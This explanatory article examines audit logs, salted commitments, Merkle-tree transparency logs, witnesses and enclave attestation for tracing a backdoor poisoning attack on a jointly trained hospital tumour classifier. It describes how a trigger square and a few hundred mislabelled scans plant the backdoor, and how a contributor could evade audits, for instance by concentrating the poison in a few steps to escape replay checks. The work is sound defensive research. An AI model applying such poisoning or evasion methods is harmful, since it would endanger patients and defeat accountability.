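# Sealed audit logs and data escrow for inspecting hidden training data after a suspected attack

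## Why nobody can check hidden training data after an attack

Several organisations can train one AI model together without showing each other their data. If the finished model misbehaves, someone may need to inspect that data, but the organisations chose this set-up so that nobody could. Sealed audit logs and data escrow address this problem through an agreement made in advance. The participants record every contribution in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, keep the data encrypted, divide the decryption key among several holders, and let a neutral party open a limited part of the data if a defined event occurs.

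In a hypothetical case, five hospitals, A to E, each hold about 200,000 scans and want a classifier that tells tumours from healthy tissue. They may not share patient images with each other, so they rent machines from a cloud company and train the model inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The model passes its tests and goes into use at the five hospitals and several clinics. Eight months later, a radiologist at one of the clinics notices that it has labelled three obvious tumours as healthy, and that all three scans have the same small bright square near one corner. She adds the square to other tumour scans, and the model labels most of them healthy, though it labels the same scans correctly without the square.

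The radiologist has found a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The most likely cause is poisoning, which means supplying training data designed to make the model misbehave. Somebody probably added the square to a few hundred tumour scans, labelled them healthy and submitted them with the rest of the data, so the model learned to treat the square as a sign of a healthy scan.

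In laboratory experiments, a few hundred poisoned samples are enough for an attack to work. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 security studies and put the number at 100 to 500. For image classifiers of the kind that radiologists use, the attack worked on 70% to 95% of marked inputs, with training sets of 10,000 to a million images. The number of poisoned images matters far more than their share of the data. A training program typically goes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images expose the model to the square 750 to 1,250 times, however much clean data surrounds them. In the hospitals' pool of a million scans, 250 images are 0.025%. The experiments largely used standard image benchmarks, and the hospital attacks described in the paper are hypothetical. Its estimate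 that such an attack would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months is based on expert judgement rather than measurement.

### What each party can see

Each hospital can read its own 200,000 scans and run the model. Hospital C can search its archive for the little square and report that it found nothing, but it would report the same thing if it were the attacker.

The cloud company can tell when each hospital connected and roughly how much data it sent, but the company received that data only in encrypted form. When the enclave shut down, the chip destroyed the key that protected the enclave's memory. The clinic has only the model and three misread scans. A regulator can demand documents from everyone but will receive five denials of wrongdoing.

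Technical detection does not help much from any of these positions. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which looks for poisoned images in a set of chest X-rays, shows what the methods need, since its defender starts with the trained model and the full training set. In the hospital case, nobody ever had the full training set. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, called this conflict between confidentiality and accountability a paradox, because only the owners can view the data that someone else needs to inspect.

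Even if investigators knew that the bad scans came in through Hospital C, they might not know who planted them. An insider with routine access to the image archive or an intruder could have done it without the management's knowledge. A log and a deposit can help with the narrower question of which contributor the data came from, but not with finding the culprit.

### What the hardware proves

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report for the US standards agency NIST, describes a gap in ordinary encryption. Ordinary encryption protects data on the disk and on the network, but a computer normally decrypts data to work on it, and privileged software on the machine can then read it. An enclave closes this gap. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a fresh key, which the operator's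 software never has, and uses it to encrypt whatever the enclave holds in memory.

The hospitals still have to know that they are talking to a real enclave and that it runs the program they agreed on. They check this through attestation, a report signed by the hardware that states which code the enclave runs. The report identifies the code by its hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one pixel of an image gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the results with a key derived from secrets burned in at the factory. Hospital A checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks that the report contains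 a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old report. Then it compares the hashes with values it computed by building the program itself from public source code. Hospital A sends its scans only if everything matches.

Trask and colleagues have used this in practice to run a Google DeepMind model on another organisation's private test questions, without either side seeing the other's secret. Their pilot was an evaluation and involved no training, but it used the same kind of protection.

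The hospitals' training run would produce the same hashes and an equally valid signature whether all five hospitals sent honest scans or Hospital C's batch included 250 marked tumours labelled healthy, because the program is identical in both cases. Both reports would also be true, since the program's job is to fit whatever labelled scans arrive, and it would have done so correctly each time.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one widely used enclave technology, says that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Attestation usually proves even less about the data. According to *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024), ordinary attestation reports typically contain no hash of the datasets, because the data may not be available yet when the hardware takes its measurement.

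It is worth building a poison filter into the training program, and attestation would then show that the filter ran. But a filter catches only the kinds of attack its designers thought of. In *UTrace*, a study of how to trace poisoning back to its source, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) conclude that the checks available for private joint training stop some attacks but cannot stop all of them. The hospitals would still need a way to investigate an attack that got past the filter.

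Each hospital could also publish a commitment to its data before training. A commitment is a short value that fixes the data without revealing them, and that others can check when the owner shows the data later. A simple version is a hash of the data mixed with a secret random number, which keeps outsiders from guessing the contents and testing the guess. If the enclave rejects scans that do not match the commitments, nobody can change a dataset halfway through training. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* that this deprives attackers of an advantage, because they must now design poison that works whatever the other participants supply. They also say that commitments do not stop anyone from providing bad data. Hospital C can commit to 250 poisoned images as easily as to clean ones, but it cannot later pass off a cleaned-up set as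 the original if someone is able to inspect the data.

Even the narrow claim about the code fails if the chip maker and the machine's owner collude. Asad and colleagues also list recent attacks that can break enclaves when the attacker has physical access to the running machine. In an older case they cite, researchers extracted the root secret from first-generation AMD chips, which made it possible to forge reports. If a report were forged, the training code itself could have planted the backdoor, so the cloud company would be a suspect along with the five hospitals.

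### Who could cheat, and what that demands

The hospitals are contributors, which supply data that the others cannot see. The cloud company is the operator, which runs the machines. The arrangement adds an escrow agent, several trustees and an arbiter. The escrow agent stores the deposit, meaning the encrypted scans or records derived from them, and cannot read it alone. Each trustee holds one share of the decryption key, and no share can decrypt anything by itself. The arbiter, who is neutral between the hospitals, examines whatever the trustees open and reports a finding. Any of these parties can cheat, and four requirements follow from the ways they can do so.

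The easiest way for a guilty contributor to hide an attack is to change the data afterwards. Suppose the five hospitals agree, eight months later, to waive secrecy and show an investigator everything. Hospital C removes the 250 poisoned scans and hands over the rest. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) stress in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that even an entirely trustworthy auditor can't prevent this, because the parties can alter their data, maliciously or by accident, before the auditor sees it. This is why *the record must be fixed before the dispute*. A record made when the data is contributed has to include the poisoned scans, because the attacker needs them to go in.

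A party that cannot swap its data may still be able to defeat an audit by claiming to have lost them. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) points out that in Cerebro, a system in which parties commit to their data and must resubmit them for an audit, the others have no definitive way to disprove such a claim. Data can also be missing for honest reasons. Rose and colleagues note that data owners may be unavailable by the time of an investigation, or that privacy law may have obliged them to delete sensitive records. The operator and the escrow agent can lose records too. Enclave hardware does not guarantee availability, since whoever controls the power can end the run, and a log stored only on the operator's machines can disappear with them. The hospitals could agree to treat missing data as an admission of guilt, which would deter liars but also condemn a hospital whose disks failed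 or that obeyed an erasure order. It is better to require that someone other than the contributor still have the data when a dispute arises.

Keeping the scans creates a new danger, because a store of a million patient scans is worth stealing. If enough trustees act together, they can open the deposit secretly, and the hospitals might never find out because copying a file leaves the original in place. Someone could also invent an incident as a pretext for opening it. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that people may report misclassifications to overload the system or to incriminate a particular data owner. Faking the evidence looks feasible. In *Birds look like cars* (2025), an attacker trained existing classifiers a little further so that small marks in the corners of skin-lesion images and bone X-rays changed the answer about 85% of the time. A dishonest clinic could do the same to its own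 copy of the tumour model and then present that copy as the hospitals' work. The arbiter could also leak the scans after seeing them. *INTCC* (2026), a design for computing on other people's confidential data, raises the same objection to auditors generally, since an auditor who receives source code or execution records in readable form could steal trade secrets. These risks lead to the requirement that *no one opens the data alone or unseen*, including the arbiter.

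The last requirement is that *the finding can be trusted*, above all by the party it goes against. An arbiter may take a bribe, favour one hospital, or honestly misread the evidence. Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner, so they judge their method by how many culprits it catches while accusing very few innocent parties. A hospital that loses will ask whether the opened scans are really the ones the model learned from, whether the method of analysis is sound, and who paid the arbiter.

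### From contribution to finding

In order, the arrangement runs as follows:

1. The hospitals agree on the events that permit an opening, and choose the escrow agent, the trustees and the arbiter.
2. Each hospital commits to its scans, and the log records who supplied what, when and for which training run.
3. The hospitals check the enclave's attestation and send their encrypted scans, and the enclave trains the model.
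4. The escrow agent stores the deposit and the trustees receive their key shares.
5. Someone reports a suspected backdoor, with evidence.
6. If the evidence meets the agreed definition, enough trustees act together to open a limited part, in a way the hospitals can see.
7. The arbiter checks the opened data against the commitments, examines them and reports a finding.

No deployed system is known to combine all these parts. Enclaves are in commercial use for medical data. Microsoft's *Accelerating healthcare AI innovation with zero trust technology* describes a 2021 demonstration in which the owner of an algorithm, the holder of the patient data and the platform between them could not see one another's secrets. That system tested finished models and did not train new ones. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported in September 2026 that seven hospitals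 were trying out a shared platform on real clinical data. That platform is federated, so the data stay with each hospital and are not gathered in an enclave.

Research prototypes come closer, but each provides only part of what such a check needs. ExclaveFL, by Guo and colleagues, produces a signed record of each training step that links hashes of the input data, the code and the output, and it slows training by less than 12%. Its auditor sees the hashes but not the scans, so it could confirm that Hospital C's dataset was used and still miss the 250 images. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a signed, append-only record of a training run that lets a verifier check whether a given sample was used. In tests on language models of up to about two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The verifier must already have a suspicious sample to check, and in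 the hospital case only the attacker has one.

UTrace, from Rose and colleagues, comes closest to a deposit. It splits records of the training process into shares held by the model's owners, so an investigation can go ahead after the contributors have left. But it assumes that whoever reports an incident is honest, and it gives its list of suspects to the model's owners, who in the hospital case could well be the five hospitals.

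## Recording contributions so that they cannot be changed later

The contribution log is append-only, meaning that the log keeper (whoever runs the log) can add entries at the end but cannot alter, delete or reorder earlier ones without leaving evidence. The log holds only a short entry about each batch of scans, not the scans themselves.

### What one entry contains

Suppose Hospital C sends its 200,000 scans to the enclave in 200 batches of 1,000 and submits one log entry per batch. Each entry names Hospital C and carries its digital signature, a value that only the holder of C's private key can compute and anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature stops Hospital B from entering a poisoned batch under C's name. It also makes it hard for C to deny submitting a batch later, although C could still claim that someone stole its key.

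The entry then identifies the training run, for example by a hash of the agreed program and its settings. Hospital C may have supplied clean scans for an earlier model, and without this field it could present the entry for those scans as the relevant one.

An entry records both when Hospital C says it signed and when the log keeper added the entry. The log keeper's time is better evidence, because a signer can write any date. The last field is the commitment to the batch's contents.

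An internet standard called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) already covers most of this. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out the scheme for software suppliers, but it works for any signed statement. The issuer signs a statement and sends it to a "transparency service", which checks the signature, applies its admission rules, adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed proof of entry that anyone can check offline. If the contents are too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer signs a hash of them instead.

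Two of the scheme's rules would suit the hospitals. The service must put its own admission rules in the log, so it cannot quietly relax them for one contributor. An issuer may register the same statement with several services, which protects the record if one log disappears.

The architecture is a Proposed Standard of the IETF, the body that sets technical standards for the internet, and the IETF prepared the final file on 30 June 2026. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), the companion specification for how programs communicate with such a service, was still a draft in May 2026.

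### Why a plain hash gives patients away

A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Suppose each scan comes with a record of the patient's date of birth, sex and one of 500 diagnoses. A century has about 36,500 dates, so there are 36,500 × 2 × 500 = 36.5 million possible records. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second can try them all in 37 seconds. If Hospital C publishes a plain hash of the record, anyone who reads the log can find the record that produces it.

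Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the same problem with a public log of email addresses, where attackers could hash long lists of likely addresses and look for matches. A whole scan has too many pixels to guess, but someone who already has a copy, such as a former employee, could hash it and confirm that a particular patient's scan is in the tumour dataset.

A commitment includes a secret random number, called a salt, which prevents both attacks. For a record *m*, the hospital picks a random 32-byte salt *r* and publishes H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function. An attacker who guesses the record correctly still cannot confirm the guess without also guessing *r*, which has 2^256 possible values.

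A commitment must conceal the data and also prevent the contributor from later passing off different data as the original. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) calls these properties hiding and binding. The salt provides hiding. It does not weaken binding, because Hospital C cannot feasibly find another salt that makes a cleaned-up scan produce the old hash.

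Every scan needs its own salt. If one salt covered a whole batch, showing the arbiter a single scan would reveal the salt and expose the records of the other 999 patients to guessing.

If Hospital C loses a scan's salt, nobody can match the scan to its commitment any more. Valsorda's server saves each original value before logging its hash, because losing the value would look the same as refusing to show it. The hospitals should therefore deposit the salts along with the data. Salts also make lawful deletion easier, because once every copy of a patient's scan and its salt is gone, the hash left in the log is of no use to anyone.

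### Eight entries and one root

Readers could check that a log is append-only by downloading all of it every day and comparing it with yesterday's copy. A Merkle tree gives them the same assurance with far less data. It is a tree of hashes in which each value is the hash of the two values below it. With eight entries, it looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
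         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
      h12     h34          h56     h78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the entries, so h6 is the hash of entry 6. One level up, h56 = H(h5, h6), and above that h5678 = H(h56, h78). The single hash at the top, called the log root, summarises every entry in the log at that moment. If someone changes one letter of entry 2, h2 changes, and so do h12, h1234 and the root. The log keeper signs each new root and sends it to the hospitals.

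Suppose entry 6 is Hospital C's, and the arbiter wants to know whether it is really in the log. The log keeper answers with an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The arbiter does the following:

1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Combine it with h5 to get h56 = H(h5, h6).
3. Combine that with h78 to get h5678 = H(h56, h78).
4. Combine h1234 with the result to get H(h1234, h5678), and compare this with the signed root.

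If the two match, the log contains entry 6 exactly as the arbiter has it. To fake the proof, the log keeper would need other hashes that lead from a different entry to the same root, and finding them is infeasible. The sample receipt from Birkholz and colleagues has the same form, with a tree size of eight, a position and three hashes.

A consistency proof shows whether today's log still contains everything that was in an earlier one. Suppose Hospital A saved the root on Monday, when the log had six entries and the root was H(h1234, h56). By Friday the log has eight entries, and the log keeper sends Hospital A the hashes h1234, h56 and h78. Hospital A first computes H(h1234, h56) and checks it against Monday's root. Then it computes h5678 = H(h56, h78), followed by H(h1234, h5678), and checks the result against Friday's root.

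If both checks succeed, Friday's log begins with Monday's six entries in the same order. If the log keeper had replaced entry 2 on Wednesday, h1234 would have changed. The new value would fail the check against Monday's root, and the old value would fail the one against Friday's.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof. A log with 2^20 (1,048,576) entries could hold a separate entry for each of the hospitals' million scans. An inclusion proof would then need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash, compared with about 34 megabytes for the full bottom row of the tree. Consistency proofs grow just as slowly.

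The same structure works within a batch. Hospital C can arrange its 1,000 salted hashes in a small tree and use the root as the commitment in the log entry. Ten hashes are then enough to show that a particular scan belongs to the batch, without revealing the other 999 scans.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) checks this kind of design with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Earlier analyses had simplified the log to a list or a trusted database, but this one models the tree and both kinds of proof. The security property holds even if the log keeper is malicious, because readers verify everything the keeper sends them. However, readers need to be able to reach the log, and a reader who is refused access has to assume the worst.

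### How Certificate Transparency arose and what it caught

The longest practical experience with such logs comes from web security. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a certain key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers accept certificates from several hundred authorities, and any of them can issue one for any address.

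In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency* that someone used one of them to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month. It did not have records of all the false certificates, so the full number may never be known. The company was bankrupt by late September.

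Laurie and others at Google responded with a system that records every certificate in a public, append-only log. The owner of a web address can check the log to see whether someone has obtained a certificate for it. Google opened the first log in March 2013, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*.

People have used the logs to catch several authorities issuing certificates improperly. In 2015, Google's monitoring program found a certificate for google.com that Symantec had issued in an internal test without Google's authorisation. EFF, the digital rights group, noted that it was valid for only one day and that nothing suggested malice. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* counts more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains over several years. In 2017 SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, found over 100 more that Symantec had issued without proper checks, and all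 the major browsers eventually stopped trusting the company. The French authority Certinomis lost Mozilla's trust in a similar way after Ayer found a certificate for test.com. SSLMate runs a monitoring service, so it has an interest in publicising these failures, but Certificate Transparency's own history agrees on the outcomes. That history also describes how the logs exposed WoSign, a Chinese authority that had backdated certificates, which is a good reason not to rely on the time a signer records.

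Besides cryptography, this system needed someone to read the logs. Laurie warns that a log too large for anyone to watch may as well not exist. Browsers also had to reject certificates that were not in a log, since otherwise an attacker could leave a false certificate out. Chrome began to require logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, five years after the first log opened, and Apple followed for those issued after 15 October.

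The hospitals can easily copy the browsers' rule by having the enclave reject any batch that has no inclusion proof. They can be stricter than the web because a hospital can wait for the proof before training begins. Certificate authorities did not want to wait for a log to finish adding each certificate, so log operators give them a signed promise to add it later, usually within 24 hours.

Monitoring works much less well for a contribution log than for a certificate log. Google could recognise the Symantec certificate because the log entry listed "google.com" and Google knew that it had not asked for one. When Hospital A reads one of Hospital C's entries, it sees a name, a time and a commitment that looks like random bytes. Each hospital can watch for entries that someone else has made in its name, but none of them can spot a poisoned batch. A contribution log therefore mostly preserves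 evidence until something else, such as the radiologist's discovery, reveals the attack.

### When different readers see different histories

The certificate logs also showed that a log keeper can sign two different versions of the same log, which security researchers call a split view. In May 2016 it emerged that Izenpe, a Spanish authority that ran its own log, had reused the log's signing key for tests and inadvertently produced two versions of the log under that key. Izenpe lost its status as a log operator. A dishonest log keeper could create a split view on purpose.

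Suppose the log keeper colludes with Hospital C. During training, the keeper shows the enclave and the other hospitals a log containing C's commitment to the poisoned batch. Eight months later, the keeper shows the arbiter a second log with a commitment to a cleaned-up batch in the same position. Both logs have correct trees, valid signatures and working inclusion proofs. No consistency proof can connect the two logs, but nobody will ask for one unless someone compares their roots.

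If anyone does compare them, the evidence is conclusive, because the log keeper has signed two roots that cannot both be right. An honest log keeper faces little risk of false accusation. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency, cites a proof that nobody can frame an honest certificate log for misbehaviour.

Laurie originally planned for browsers and web servers to pass roots to one another during ordinary connections. Newer designs use witnesses instead. A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed for that log. It needs to store only one root per log, so it costs very little to run. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

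If readers accept any *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, any two groups of *k* witnesses have at least 2*k* − *n* members in common. When two of three signatures are required, the groups share at least one witness, so a log keeper could get two conflicting histories signed only if that witness knowingly signed both. When three of ten are required, the groups need not overlap, so a log keeper could show one history to three honest witnesses and another to three more. Valsorda points out that the parties monitoring such a log would need signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses, because any group of eight includes at least one member of any group of three.

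A log keeper can also hide recent entries by sending a reader an old root that the witnesses signed. Valsorda's first version did not prevent this, and he recommends checking the time on the witnesses' signatures to prevent it.

The five hospitals could act as witnesses for their own log. If every root needs four of their five signatures, any two groups of signers share at least three hospitals, so Hospital C would need two accomplices to support a split view. But all five may prefer that nobody finds out whose data caused the harm, so at least one witness should come from outside the group.

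Public witness services exist, though most are still trials. TrustFabric, the Google team that builds much of this software, lists two witnesses on Transparency.dev, a development one that nobody should rely on and a more stable staging one. It is still preparing a witness for production use. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs but has no launch date for a production version. Valsorda's company, Geomys, also runs a staging witness and warns users in *The Navigli Staging Witness* to expect bugs.

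The number of machines can also overstate the number of independent witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 special-purpose witness devices. TrustFabric operates all of them, so a reader worried about collusion should count them as one witness. The hospitals' log is small enough that capacity does not seem to be an obstacle, but it is difficult to find several independent organisations that will promise to keep signing for years. For now, the hospitals would probably have to appoint their own, such as a university and a patient group.

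### Who should keep the log

The simplest choice is to let the cloud company keep the log, since it already has the machines, but the company may itself be a suspect. Mih (2026), in a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a format for logs of this kind. A single party keeps the entries, and outside witnesses check the log's roots and retain or countersign them. The witnesses make the log hard to rewrite, but they hold only the roots, so they cannot restore entries that the company deletes. Each hospital would therefore at least have to keep its own entries and receipts.

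If the consortium shares the log instead, every hospital holds a full copy, and a deletion succeeds only if all five agree to it. This takes few resources with five members and keeps the entries hidden from outsiders. However, a clinic that uses the model cannot see the log and has to trust the hospitals' account of it.

A public log solves the clinic's problem because anyone can check it, but it exposes information about the hospitals and its entries are permanent. If the format allows free text, someone may add abusive or illegal material, which the log keeper cannot remove without breaking the tree. Valsorda stores hashes even of public values, partly to prevent this.

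A shared log whose roots go to outside witnesses is the best compromise for the hospitals. Only the consortium sees the entries, and a clinic or regulator can later check any entry it receives against a root that a witness signed before the dispute began. The receipts should also go to the arbiter, so that the hospitals cannot withhold them.

### What the entries reveal anyway

Salted commitments hide the scans, but each entry still shows who made a contribution, roughly how big it is and when it arrived. Certificate logs have long had this problem. Eskandarian and colleagues describe companies that did not want to log certificates for their internal servers because the server names would become public.

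In the hospitals' log, the names alone would reveal who is taking part in the project. The number of batches indicates how many tumour patients a hospital treats, and a competitor might infer from a sudden rise in Hospital D's entries that the hospital has taken over another practice. Birkholz and colleagues warn that outsiders can compare a log with other records and work out the order in which an organisation built, signed and uploaded its files. Even witnesses that see only roots normally learn how many entries the log has, because the signed root includes that number.

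The hospitals can limit these leaks by using code names, submitting batches on a fixed schedule and adding dummy records to small batches so that all batches look the same size. But this also hides details the arbiter may want, such as whether Hospital C added an unusually small batch an hour before the deadline. The hospitals can therefore put each batch's true size and time inside the committed data, which readers of the log cannot see but the arbiter can read after an opening.

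### Bad data and near-identical copies

A log entry, like a commitment on its own, is not evidence that the data are good. Birkholz and colleagues state that an issuer can register a false statement, and that registration "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checks on whether the log works correctly from a check on whether its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do only some of these checks and think they have finished.

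A narrower weakness of exact hashes is that they match only identical files, which could matter a great deal in an investigation. Suppose a former employee of Hospital C gives the arbiter a marked scan and says that it was in the training data. If the file is identical to the one C submitted, the arbiter can combine it with the salt from the deposit and get a match. If the employee saved it in another format or cropped the border, the hash is completely different and the arbiter learns nothing from the comparison. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe a similar difficulty with asking whether a document is in a training set. They write that overlap is a fuzzy concept, so a useful search may have to accept approximate matches.

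Even if Hospitals B and C submit the same file, different salts make their commitments look unrelated, so nobody can tell from the log that the files are duplicates. Some image fingerprints stay similar when the images are similar, but publishing them would bring back the privacy problem that the salts solved, because anyone with a patient's scan could look for a close match. The arbiter therefore has to search the opened scans themselves for near-identical copies, and can use the log to confirm that those scans are the ones Hospital C committed to.

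## Proving that the logged data are the data the model learned from

The contribution log records what each hospital committed to supply, but it doesn't show what went into the model. Suppose Hospital C logs a commitment to 1,000 clean scans and then sends the enclave a different batch that includes the marked tumours. If the training program never compares the batch with the commitment, the model learns the backdoor. An arbiter who later opens C's deposit finds 1,000 clean scans that match the log, and so clears C.

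The same gap could lead the arbiter to blame an innocent hospital. Suppose a technician at Hospital D mislabels some tumour scans that happen to have a bright calibration mark in one corner. The hospital logs the batch, notices the mistake and asks the operator to leave the batch out of training. The log is append-only, so the entry stays. Eight months later the arbiter opens the batch and finds marked tumour scans labelled healthy, although the model was never trained on them.

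The operator, a cloud company, can also interfere. It cannot read the encrypted batches, but it passes them from the network to the enclave, so it can drop some or deliver others twice. If the training program accepts data from anyone, the company can add its own batch. The arbiter therefore needs another record, made during training, that links the finished model to particular log entries.

### A signed record of what the enclave used

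The hospitals already run the training program in an enclave, so that program can keep the record. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Find the log entry, and check the contributor's signature and the inclusion proof.
2. Decrypt the batch, hash every scan with its salt and rebuild the batch's small tree.
3. Compare the root of that tree with the commitment, and reject the batch if they differ.
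4. Train on the batch and add the entry's position to a list.

After training, the program hashes the model. The chip then signs a report containing the list of batches and the hashes of the program and the model. The arbiter can compare the list with the log. Hospital D's withdrawn batch has a log entry but is not on the list, so it cannot have caused the backdoor.

The operator could run the program twice, once with Hospital B's data and once without, and both runs would produce genuine reports. Only the hash of the model in use shows which report applies to it. The hash also exposes a copy that someone altered after training, such as one that a dishonest clinic presents as the hospitals' work.

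ExclaveFL, by Guo and colleagues, applies this idea to federated learning, in which each contributor trains on its own data and sends a central model owner only the resulting changes to the model. Each round has four tasks. A contributor trains the model locally, then adds random noise to the result so that it reveals less about individual records. The model owner combines the contributors' results, then updates the shared model.

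Each task runs in its own protected virtual machine, and the hardware signs a report containing hashes of the task's code, inputs and outputs. For local training, the inputs are the commitment to the dataset and the hash of the current shared model, and the output is the hash of the newly trained model. The participant also signs the report and registers it in an append-only log. The dataset is stored on a disk image with a Merkle tree over its blocks, and the virtual machine checks each block as it reads it.

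An auditor turns these statements into a graph. After discarding any with invalid signatures, the auditor draws a point for each remaining task, and connects two points when the output hash of one task matches an input hash of the other. An honest run gives unbroken paths from every dataset to the final model. Several kinds of cheating damage the graph in recognisable ways:

- If someone alters a model on its way between two tasks, the hashes no longer match and a connection is missing.
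- If a contributor changes the training code, its point carries a code hash that is not on the agreed list.
- If a contributor skips the noise or resubmits an old result, a connection jumps over a task or a round.
- If a contributor switches to another dataset, the commitment differs from the one it registered.

The hospitals' graph would be much simpler, with the logged batches leading into one training task and that task leading to the finished model.

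Guo and colleagues built a prototype on virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP, with four contributors. In the first version of the paper, from December 2024, five of the six models trained 5% to 9% more slowly than without protection. The sixth, a tiny image classifier, LeNet, was 29% slower because it needs so little training that the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

Most of the time spent on a report goes into hashing the data, which took 0.675 seconds per gigabyte. Creating and signing the report took another 0.022 seconds. If each of the hospitals' million scans takes up half a megabyte, hashing all 500 gigabytes once would take less than six minutes at that speed. The hospitals can therefore check every batch instead of relying on a sample.

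### Protecting the record when secrets leak

Guo and colleagues separate an enclave's two protections, confidentiality and integrity, because when confidentiality fails, integrity often fails too. An enclave typically identifies itself with a key stored in its own memory. Attackers have found many ways to work out such keys from outside, for example by watching memory accesses or power consumption. An operator who obtained the key could impersonate the enclave and send poisoned updates.

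Guo and colleagues therefore propose the "exclave", a virtual machine whose integrity does not depend on secrets in its memory. This is acceptable in federated learning because the data never leave the contributor. The only remaining secret is the chip's signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. Current hardware does not fully support the design. On SEV-SNP, a virtual machine uses keys in its memory to communicate with the security processor, and anyone who steals one can obtain reports that carry the chip's genuine signature but have false contents. Guo and colleagues describe a change to the chip that would remove these keys, but their prototype ran on existing hardware.

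The five hospitals pool their scans on someone else's machines, so they cannot give up confidentiality. They can still adopt the principle that knowing a secret in the enclave's memory should not be enough to forge the record. On hardware that allows this, a leak would expose patients' scans, but the operator could not use it to change the record of whose data went into the model.

### Replaying a random sample of steps

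If the hospitals don't want to rely entirely on the enclave, they can record the training in enough detail for someone to repeat parts of it. Training consists of thousands of small steps. In each one, the program uses perhaps a few hundred scans to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. It also updates the optimiser state, a set of running values that influence later adjustments. A step can be made to give exactly the same result when repeated on the same kind of hardware with the same starting weights, optimiser state, scans and random seed. If someone secretly swapped the scans, repeating the step with the recorded ones gives a different result.

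Saving all the weights at every step would take far too much space. Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) mostly saves fingerprints instead. Each update record contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step. The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so nobody can insert an unrecorded step between the two. Once these values are fixed, the system derives a random number from them. If the number falls below a set limit, the system repeats the step and compares the results.

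Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights, replaying 1% of the steps. Training the largest model took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory.

Suppose the system replays each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a replay always exposes a false step. Then *k* false steps all go undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table gives this probability for *p* = 1%, and the share of steps the system would have to replay to catch the cheating 99% of the time.

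| False steps | Chance that all escape when 1% of steps are replayed | Share to replay for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 78% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The chance of catching a small poisoning therefore depends on how many steps it affects. Suppose the hospitals' program uses 256 scans per step, so that one pass over a million scans takes about 3,900 steps. If someone secretly swaps in 250 poisoned images at random positions, they affect about 240 steps per pass, or roughly 730 in three passes, and the chance of escaping detection is less than 0.1%. But an attacker who puts all 250 images in a single step of each pass affects only three steps in three passes and escapes 97% of the time.

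It is unclear whether a model would retain a backdoor that appeared in so few training steps. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning in amounts that earlier research found effective, but they spread the swapped text evenly over the run. Checking every batch in the enclave is much safer against a concentrated attack than replaying 1% of the steps. Neither method detects poisoned data that Hospital C has logged openly.

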